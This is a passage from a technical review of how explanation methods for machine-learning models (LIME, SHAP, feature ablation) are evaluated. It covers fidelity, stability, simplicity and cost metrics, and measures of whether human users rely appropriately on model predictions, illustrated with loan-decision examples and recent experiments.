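Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule detects harmful raises at least 80% of the time whatever the model, for some models it will also give a false alarm at least 80% of the time. This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models than for the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but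 no method did well on images.

Despite the theorem, most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, a user can run the model on many altered inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for models whose output cannot change too abruptly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. Testing a single feature, such as an applicant's income, takes far fewer runs.

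Later papers sometimes misstate this result. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem concerns what users can learn from methods that have both.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different theorem, which they checked by computer. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and place one feature above the other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. This average describes the group of models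 rather than the one in use.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing importance to groups instead. Grouping resolves the conflict in the loan example. If "late payments anywhere" counts as one feature, it adds 0.5 to the score and high debt adds 0.3, with no interaction between them. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion then all rank late payments first.

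### Measurement error or an incomplete question

Much of this research treats disagreement between measures as error. On that view, every measure estimates the same quantity, fidelity, and better baselines, more samples and stricter tests should bring the estimates together. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that "fidelity" does not name a definite quantity until the researcher has made three choices:

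- **The claim:** what the explanation asserts about the model, and so what counts as a favourable result. For example, the score should fall when the named features are missing.
- **The comparisons:** which altered inputs to try.
- **The combination:** how to turn the results into one number, such as an average or a correlation.

They show that all eight measures they sorted by claim fit this scheme exactly. For instance, comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve test the same claim and differ only in the comparisons they use.

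Shanklin and colleagues construct an example to show that such choices can reverse a ranking. It consists of a model with four features, an input that the model scores at 20, and three attributions for that input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
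|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The scores are exact, with no random sampling, so more data would not change them. Infidelity here tests whether the attributions predict the effect of removing one feature at a time, while the other two measures test pairs. This is strong evidence that not all disagreement is error. The linear example of Picard and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because setting a feature to zero and shifting it are different comparisons with different correct answers.

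The 11 replacements for photographs are harder to explain this way, because they all attempt the same comparison, with an image that lacks the information in certain pixels. If the ranking changes because a classifier sees objects in the replacement pixels, the experiment has failed to make that comparison, which is ordinary measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues accept that approximating an agreed comparison poorly would be error, but they leave open whether choosing a baseline is part of specifying the comparison or of carrying it out. Their account therefore does not settle the best-documented disagreement in the field.

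The scheme also doesn't cover remove-and-retrain, because that measure changes the model, so its conflicts with deletion need a separate explanation. The scheme covers attributions and lists of features, but not the free-text explanations on which two measures disagreed about half the time. It can't explain why a single measure, with all three choices fixed, ranks methods differently from one image to the next. Those differences must come from the images, the methods or random variation.

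A more basic problem is that the scheme accepts bad measures as easily as good ones. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed rewards explanations for naming features that make no difference to the score, yet it meets all of Shanklin and colleagues' formal conditions. Fitting the scheme therefore shows how a measure differs from others, but not that the difference is justified. Shanklin and colleagues look for that justification in the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it. Their test case was notices that tell applicants why a lender refused them credit. There, the purpose and rules narrowed the choice of baseline but did not settle how to divide a joint effect between interacting features.

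## Stability, distinctness, coverage, simplicity and cost of an explanation method

Unlike fidelity, the other method-level criteria mostly do not depend on whether an explanation describes the model accurately. They are easier to measure, because a researcher can rerun or time the method, compare its outputs or count features, but an explanation can meet them and still be false.

### Identity

The identity criterion requires identical inputs to get identical explanations. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) illustrates it with a house priced 20,000 above average. One run of the method attributes the difference to the size and the pool, and the next attributes it to the location and the garage, so the user cannot tell which explanation is right.

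LIME can fail in this way because it fits its linear model to a random sample of altered inputs. Suppose it uses only four copies of the input, one of them the unaltered original, to explain the score of the loan applicant who has all three marks. The table shows three possible runs.

| Marks removed in the other three copies | Scores, original first | Bank record | Credit file | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
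| Bank record; credit file; debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bank record; both late-payment marks; debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Credit file; both late-payment marks; debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each linear model has four numbers to fit (three coefficients and an intercept) and four copies to fit them to, so it matches its copies exactly and LIME's distance weights make no difference. Depending on the run, the late payments at this bank appear to matter more than anything else or not at all. In practice LIME draws hundreds or thousands of copies, which reduces the variation between runs, but halving it takes about four times as many copies.

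A researcher measures identity by explaining the same input many times and reporting the share of identical explanations or the variance of each attribution. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) scored the stability of LIME and SHAP on three datasets, where 1 is perfect stability. In one set-up, LIME scored between 0.20 and 0.81 for the stability of the features it selected, while SHAP scored 1.00. Both methods still had only low to moderate fidelity.

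Honegger counts a method as failing if the user has to fix the random seed to get the same result twice. This is reasonable, because fixing the seed hides the variation without removing it. But he also argues that a method with any random element cannot be accurate, which is too strict, because attributions that vary by 0.001 between runs would not mislead anyone.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, therefore measure how much of a feature ranking holds up across runs. They treat each feature's attributions over many runs as a distribution, and define the distance between two features as

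1 − (area shared by the two distributions) / (area covered by either).

Suppose two features' attributions average 0.30 and 0.25, and each follows a bell-shaped distribution across runs. If both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the distance between the distributions is 0.55. If both have a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance is 0.99 and the features' order is reliable. An explanation's score is the largest *k* for which the top *k* features are all at least a chosen distance apart.

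Each method was run 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. For random forests, SHAP's score was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. DiCE, which derives its explanations from counterfactuals, did much worse. On one dataset, random attributions scored at least as high as DiCE in 96% of cases.

This score also depends on the model being explained, because even a perfectly repeatable method scores lower when two features really are equally important. In the loan example, exact Shapley values give each late-payment feature 0.25 on every run, so the distance between the two values is 0 and *k* cannot exceed 2.

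Users can also change LIME's repeatability through the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. *s-LIME* (2022) reports an earlier finding that a wider kernel makes LIME vary less between runs, as expected, since a narrow kernel gives only a few copies much weight. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) found the opposite on images, possibly because a higher setting there also seems to have spread the copies over a larger neighbourhood. The higher setting also made the explanations less faithful close to the input.

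### Stability under small changes

Similar inputs should get similar explanations. Surveys call this stability, continuity or robustness, and two common measures of it start the same way. The researcher makes many slightly altered copies *x*′ of an input *x*, all within a fixed distance, and compares their attributions *φ*:

- local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖
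- maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Lower values are better for both. Suppose a model uses two features, and the original input gets attributions of 0.30 and 0.10.

| Copy | Distance from the original input | Attributions | Change in attributions | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
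| B | 0.02 | 0.30, 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Maximum sensitivity is 0.05, from copy A, and the local Lipschitz estimate is 1.0, from copy B. Average sensitivity, the mean change, is 0.035. All three depend on the units, because an income in pounds would outweigh a feature that is either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore put the features on a common scale first. Maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate are lower limits, since an untested copy might give a higher value.

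With a method like LIME, these measures also pick up random variation between runs. If a second run on the unaltered input would also shift the attributions by 0.02, the shift for copy B can't be attributed to the change in the input. The Lipschitz estimate is affected most because it divides this variation by a very small distance. A researcher can detect the problem by first measuring how much the attributions vary between runs on the original input.

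Honegger tests stability across a whole dataset instead. For models that predict a number, he uses a rank correlation to check whether the cases closest to a given case also have the closest explanations. For classifiers, he groups the explanations into clusters and expects all cases with the same predicted class to fall into the same cluster. This second test is doubtful because a bank may refuse one applicant for late payments and another for a very low income, and their explanations ought to differ.

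### Separability

Separability requires that different inputs get different explanations. Honegger checks this by explaining a sample of distinct cases and looking for duplicate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the score as the share of cases, or pairs of cases, whose explanations differ.

Applied literally, separability penalises correct explanations. Suppose two loan applicants have the same three marks but live in different towns. The bank's formula does not use the town, so both score 0.9 for the same reasons. They should get the same explanation, but a method that gives them the same explanation fails the criterion. A method that wrongly gave the town some importance for one of them would pass.

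Honegger accepts that two different inputs can correctly receive identical explanations. In his example, two fraudulent card payments differ only in the weather, which the model ignores. He therefore limits the distinctness criterion to models with no more degrees of freedom than they need to represent their predictions, but few users could confirm that a neural network meets this condition. It is more practical to count only pairs of inputs that differ in a feature the researcher has shown to affect the model's output.

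Random attributions are almost never identical, so they get a perfect separability score. LIME's random sampling can help it on separability because it makes explanations vary, even for the same input, which hurts LIME on identity.

### Novelty and representativeness

Dembinsky and colleagues trace novelty and representativeness back past the 2019 survey by Carvalho and colleagues to a 2018 framework by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec.

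An input is novel if it lies far from the training data, where the model's prediction, and so any explanation of it, may have little support. One way to measure novelty is to divide the average distance from the input to its nearest training cases, such as the closest five, by the average distance between random pairs of training cases. If these averages are 0.5 and 2, the result is 0.25 and the input is ordinary. A result above 1 would be a warning sign. Researchers can also estimate how densely the training data fill the region around the input, or use an outlier detector. Dembinsky and colleagues list these tools for checking whether a counterfactual is realistic, and they work equally well on the original input.

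LIME and SHAP would get the same novelty score for the same applicant, so novelty cannot help anyone choose between them. The score is more useful as a note beside the explanation. For example, the bank could warn its loan officers that hardly any past borrowers had late payments in their credit file but none at the bank.

Representativeness is the number of cases an explanation covers. For a rule, it is the share of cases that meet the rule's condition. Over the eight possible loan applicants:

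| Rule | Applicants covered | Share of those the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments at this bank and high debt: refuse | 2 of 8 | 100% |
| Late payments at this bank: refuse | 4 of 8 | 100% |
| Late payments in either place: refuse | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Any applicant: refuse | 8 of 8 | 75% |

The third rule is the best of these because it covers the most applicants without error. However, it does badly on separability because every applicant it covers gets the same explanation. Coverage and separability conflict for any explanation that applies to more than one kind of case. By contrast, a table of Shapley values for one applicant describes only applicants with the same marks.

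Researchers define the terms differently here too. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, point out that Carvalho and colleagues define completeness by the number of cases an explanation covers, while another survey defines it by how much of the model's behaviour the explanation describes. Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of inputs for which a method can produce a valid explanation. LIME may fail to produce one when the model gives every altered copy of an input the same decision, because there is then no difference to explain.

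### Simplicity

The simplest way to measure an explanation's size is to count its parts. Researchers count the features whose values exceed some threshold in an attribution, the leaves or levels of a decision tree, the conditions in a set of rules, the changed features in a counterfactual, and the words in free text.

A count treats a feature with a tiny attribution like one that dominates. Entropy avoids this. The researcher divides each attribution's absolute value by the total to get its share *p*, and computes

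entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the importance, and ln *n* when *n* features share it equally. For the applicant with all three marks, the Shapley values of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3 are 31%, 31% and 38% of the total. The entropy of these shares is 1.095, just below the maximum of 1.099 for three features.

Attributions of 0, 0 and 0.3, like those in the first LIME run above, have an entropy of 0, which makes them as simple as possible by this measure. But they leave out the late payments, the only reason for the refusal. Lower entropy is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if the two are about equally faithful.

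### Running time and range of use

Researchers usually time a method on a fixed model, dataset and computer. They may also work out how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, which is more useful to someone with a different computer. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. The loan model needs eight runs. At a thousandth of a second per run, a model with 20 features would take about 17 minutes per explanation, and one with 30 features about 12 days. KernelSHAP needs fewer runs because it samples the combinations, but its results vary somewhat with the sample. Feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output, needs only one run per feature plus the original.

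A method built for one kind of model can often save time by using the model's structure. TreeSHAP, for example, computes SHAP values efficiently for decision trees and combinations of them, but a bank that switched from decision trees to a neural network would have to replace it. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work with almost any model. Dembinsky and colleagues found no metric for the range of models a method works with, and they treat it as a fact about the method that a user can look up.

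The type of data also matters. Velmurugan and colleagues note that researchers designed most explanation methods for images and text, then adapted them to tables. Tables often mix numbers with categories, and their neighbouring columns may be unrelated, whereas neighbouring pixels are usually related.

### Trade-offs

A method that always returns the same explanation, such as "high debt", is perfectly repeatable and stable, uses one feature, covers every case and takes no time. It fails separability, but a method that divides each of the input's values by 100 and presents the results as attributions passes both identity and separability, and is very stable, for any model. Neither method runs the model, so neither can provide any information about it. For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues rank fidelity first, then repeatability and stability, then simplicity and plausibility. They treat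 coverage and efficiency as a bonus, but accept that some uses may call for a different order.

Fidelity also limits how stable an explanation can be. In the earlier example, a £100 rise in income raised the total of the Shapley values by 0.6. With three features, the explanation changes least when each value rises by 0.2, a straight-line distance of 0.35. So any method with local accuracy must have a maximum sensitivity of at least 0.35 at that income.

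One response is a measure that Conti and colleagues describe, called relative output stability. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for changing sharply when the score does. But a model can reach the same score for different reasons. When the applicant with all three marks clears the late payments at this bank, the score stays at 0.9, while the Shapley values correctly change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3 to 0, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing by the zero change in score makes the explanation look infinitely unstable.

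### The 2026 comparison on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets. They trained a logistic regression and two combinations of decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, on each dataset. They explained up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 altered copies of each case.

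Two of their five metrics measured fidelity. The faithfulness estimate checks whether the attributions match the changes in the output when features are altered, and selectivity is a form of deletion curve. The other three metrics were average sensitivity, maximum sensitivity and entropy. They grouped the results into ten bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The table gives the lowest and highest band averages for correctly classified cases.

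| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
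| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

Feature ablation seems to score best on fidelity, but Pereira and colleagues warn that the faithfulness estimate alters features in much the same way as the method does. The three methods scored about the same on selectivity. Feature ablation's explanations were also the simplest, but its worst cases were extreme, with maximum sensitivity reaching 72.6 in one band among the wrongly classified cases.

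The models' accuracy had little to do with the quality of the explanations. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the dataset matters more, and report a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features. Part of that correlation is built into the metric, because the highest possible entropy rises with the number of features, from 1.4 for the dataset with 4 features to 7.5 for the one with 1,776. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would have shown whether the correlation had any other cause.

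LIME was the most stable method by maximum sensitivity and the least faithful by the faithfulness estimate, so it resembled a constant explanation, though less extreme. This may be due to the settings Pereira and colleagues used. Their very narrow kernel gives most altered copies almost no weight, and their form of regression pulls coefficients towards zero when the evidence is weak. Attributions that stay close to zero cannot change much. The LIME figures are also inconsistent. In the highest F1 band, the average sensitivity for correctly classified cases was 0.374 and the maximum sensitivity was 0.344, but a maximum cannot be lower than the average of the same changes. The two metrics must have used different copies or settings, so their values are not directly comparable.

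KernelSHAP was the least stable method on average in Pereira and colleagues' larger comparison, whereas Conti and colleagues found SHAP more stable than LIME. Conti and colleagues measured something different, since they never altered the input. The number of samples probably matters too. On two of their datasets, Conti and colleagues used enough samples for SHAP to return virtually identical values on every run. Pereira and colleagues' datasets had 93 features on average, and 200 samples are few for estimating that many attributions. Much of KernelSHAP's apparent sensitivity may therefore be variation between runs, which Pereira and colleagues could have measured by explaining each unaltered case twice.

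## Whether users rely on the model appropriately

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping a loan officer notice the model's mistakes. Many researchers who test explanations on people measure only whether participants trust the model more afterwards. Miller (2022) objects in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that these researchers usually cannot know whether participants should trust the model. If the model is poor, a good explanation should lower their trust.

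Ratings of trust are also a weak guide to behaviour, because trust is an attitude and reliance is what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Miller notes that people's trust ratings in experiments have not matched their actions.

Löfström and colleagues prefer appropriate trust to trust as a criterion. They want researchers to use it in place of all the subjective criteria when comparing methods, because satisfaction and similar reactions all affect which predictions a user accepts. Researchers can count those decisions, and counts are easier to compare across studies than ratings. Löfström and colleagues would still use the subjective criteria to evaluate a single method. That is sensible, because a developer cannot learn from a count whether users misread the explanation,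 ignored it or believed it too readily.

### User precision and user recall

Löfström (2023), in *On the Definition of Appropriate Trust*, treats the user as a classifier who sorts the model's predictions into right and wrong. This gives four counts:

- true trust (*Tt*): correct predictions that the user trusts
- false trust (*Ft*): wrong predictions that the user trusts
- true mistrust (*Tm*): wrong predictions that the user rejects
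- false mistrust (*Fm*): correct predictions that the user rejects

She then borrows three formulas that machine-learning researchers use to score models:

- user precision = *Tt* / (*Tt* + *Ft*)
- user recall = *Tt* / (*Tt* + *Fm*)
- appropriate trust = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low user precision indicates overreliance, which Löfström calls misuse, and low user recall indicates underreliance, or disuse. The last formula is the harmonic mean of user precision and user recall, known in machine learning as the F1 score, and is high only when both are high.

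Löfström applies the formulas to a small evaluation in which six experts judged a text classifier's predictions with the help of explanations. The experts made 24 judgements, excluding cases where the classifier was unsure. They trusted 11 of the 12 correct predictions and 7 of the 12 wrong ones, so user precision was 0.61, user recall 0.92 and appropriate trust 0.73. Löfström calls 0.73 acceptable, but someone who trusted all 24 predictions would have scored 0.67. She also says researchers need a baseline from before users see the explanation, and this evaluation had none.

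For models that predict a number, such as a house price, Löfström suggests asking the user for an interval that should contain the true value. The answer is then right or wrong, and a wider interval means the user is less certain. Researchers would have to report the width as well, since a very wide interval is almost always right.

### A test on 100 predictions

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 90 are right. One user trusts all 100. A more careful user catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 15 correct predictions.

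| | Trusting user | Careful user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions trusted (*Tt*) | 90 | 75 |
| Correct predictions rejected (*Fm*) | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong predictions trusted (*Ft*) | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (*Tm*) | 0 | 8 |
| User precision | 0.900 | 0.974 |
| User recall | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Appropriate trust (Löfström) | 0.947 | 0.898 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The trusting user scores higher than the careful user on Löfström's formula, despite catching none of the model's errors. In terms of the counts, the formula is 2*Tt* / (2*Tt* + *Ft* + *Fm*), which leaves out true mistrust. If the model made 50 more wrong predictions and the careful user rejected them all, that user's score would still be 0.898.

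Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions that the user trusts and the share of wrong predictions that the user rejects:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [*Tt* / (*Tt* + *Fm*) + *Tm* / (*Tm* + *Ft*)].

This measure ranks the two users in the opposite order. Anyone who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones scores about 0.5, however much they trust the model. A user who trusts a random 90% of the predictions therefore scores about 0.5, even though their level of trust equals the model's accuracy, so matching overall trust to accuracy is not enough.

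Which user does better depends on what each error costs. Suppose the predictions are loan approvals, a bad loan costs the bank £6,000, and turning away a good customer costs £1,000. The trusting user's errors cost £60,000 and the careful user's cost £27,000. If both kinds of error cost £1,000, the trusting user's errors cost £10,000 and the careful user's cost £17,000, so the bank is better off with the trusting user. The two users' errors cost the same in total when following a wrong prediction costs 1.875 times as much as rejecting a correct one.

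Balanced accuracy also has a relative weight for the two kinds of error built in. With 90 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, it gives each wrong one nine times the weight of each right one, which may be too much. Löfström mentions a variant of her formula, the F2 score, that puts more weight on underreliance. It would widen the trusting user's lead to 0.978 against 0.858. The opposite variant, F0.5, puts more weight on overreliance and favours the careful user by 0.942 to 0.918. A researcher who knows the loss from each kind of error can avoid choosing among these weights by adding up the losses.

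### What the user would have decided alone

Löfström's counts compare the user's final decision with the model's prediction. They do not show whether the prediction influenced the user, who may have reached the same answer independently. To find out, researchers ask the user to decide before seeing the model's advice and again afterwards. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how three schools of measurement label these combinations.

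| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
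| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the first column. Following wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting correct advice is underreliance, whatever the user thought beforehand.

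The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only the cases where exactly one of the first decision and the advice was right. It uses two measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer

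The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues in the same year, concerns whether the technology pushed the user towards a better or a worse decision. Researchers often use it in high-stakes fields. Its labels can be confusing because a user who switches from a wrong answer to a right one shows "beneficial overreliance", which is good reliance under the other two views.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications before and after seeing the advice of a model that is right on 90.

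| First decision | Advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. Under the traditional view, the officer overrelied on the model in 7 of the 10 cases where the advice was wrong. But in 4 of those 7, the officer had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. A researcher who didn't record the officer's first decision would blame the model's influence for those 4 errors, and would credit the model with 70 right answers that the officer already had.

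Researchers need to report both relative measures, because a user who always switches to the advice gets 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and a user who never switches gets the reverse. The measures also discard most of the data. In the example, they use 26 of the 100 cases, and relative self-reliance is calculated from only six. Researchers need more cases to estimate relative self-reliance when the model is more accurate.

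A drawback of asking for a first decision is that it makes people think about the case before they see the advice, which they may not do at work. All these measures also assume that each case has a known right answer, but Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has none.

### Designing the experiment

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees the model's predictions without the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used two comparison groups, one with no AI and one with the AI's recommendations but no explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), predictions improved people's decisions, and adding explanations led to no significant further improvement. If the researchers had used only a no-AI group for comparison,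 they would have wrongly concluded that explanations help.

Miller asks for a further comparison, between models of different quality. If explanations raise trust in a single model, nobody can say whether the rise is warranted. A researcher who adds random errors to one version of the model knows which version deserves more trust, and can check whether the explanation helps people notice. Miller describes three ways to do this:

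- Participants get to know two models of different quality, with explanations, and then choose which one should handle each new task.
- Each participant gets to know one model, good or bad, and then chooses between handing each task to the model and doing it alone.
- Participants work with one model on a mix of cases that it gets right and cases that it gets wrong.

In the first two designs, participants choose without seeing the model's answer, which tests whether they judge the model correctly as a whole. A bank whose officers review individual decisions needs the third design, since an officer may know that a model is good overall and still miss its errors.

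Participants must also have something to lose, because trust means accepting a risk. Miller suggests offering bonus payments for good performance or points in a game. He warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from experiments with such small stakes.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, varied model quality in an online study with 196 participants. Everyone compared two image classifiers by their accuracy figures. About half then saw a visual explanation of two further classifiers, showing which images each was uncertain about. On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, this group gave the better classifier 2.91 on average and the worse one 3.51. Newen and colleagues conclude that the visual explanation helps people calibrate their trust. But the display marked many more images as uncertain for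 the worse classifier, so participants could have just trusted the one with fewer marks. They also rated the classifiers without ever having to rely on one. Satisfaction with the explanations was about the same in both groups.

### What recent experiments found

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, up to 2025, that tested explanations and other aids and measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They counted seven studies that found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five that found a negative effect and six that found no clear effect. Explanations based on features or examples mostly made no difference. Aids that made people think harder about the case before accepting the advice did better.

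Twenty of the studies used lay participants, often on tasks outside their experience, and seven simulated the AI, so the findings may not apply to loan officers, who know their subject and answer for their decisions. The review also provides better evidence on overreliance, which thirteen studies measured, than on underreliance, which only eight measured.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a heat map or text written by a language model.

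| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved participants' accuracy, but its explanation improved only their confidence. Participants also relied on the AI too little. Cohen and colleagues had told them it was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these puzzles, participants ended up rejecting a correct answer on at least a quarter of them. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%.

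The first experiment had only 27 participants, but a second with 100 others gave a similar result. Those who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Participants who saw explanations or the AI's stated probabilities did not do significantly better than those who saw only its answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from a language model. The advice was right for 75% of the listings. Half the participants also got a written explanation of the advice. Independently of this, half saw two additional verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications.

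Mishra and colleagues count every right final decision as appropriate reliance, because with two options a person can be right only by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice. By this count, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate verdicts. The last two columns of the table show the same results scored with Löfström's formula and with balanced accuracy.

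| What participants saw | Right decisions | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Löfström's formula | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 68% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Overall advice, explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Overall advice, separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Overall advice, separate verdicts, explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
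| (Following all advice) | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Participants with explanations agreed with the model more often but showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong. More agreement still led to more correct decisions because the model was more accurate than the participants, who overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. If the model were less accurate than its users, agreeing with it more often would lead to fewer correct decisions. Löfström's score rises with agreement, while balanced accuracy hardly changes.

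When the model's separate verdicts on the photograph and the specifications agreed, participants who saw them were more likely to follow its advice. In these cases they overrode only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among participants who did not see the verdicts. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but participants seem to have taken it as confirmation.

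Each participant in the experiment saw only four cases of wrong advice, so a small improvement in catching errors could have gone unnoticed. The average gain from explanations, 2.9 points, is below the 3.7 points that Mishra and colleagues say their sample could reliably detect. They also did not record participants' first decisions, so nobody can calculate relative AI reliance or self-reliance from the data. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair.

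More persuasive explanations do not seem to make users rely on the model more appropriately. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without improving average accuracy.

### Meta-analyses

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between given options. People with predictions and explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, and people with predictions alone by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Both figures include a correction for small samples.

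An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would outperform about 54% of those without one. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, an effect of this size would be about one percentage point.

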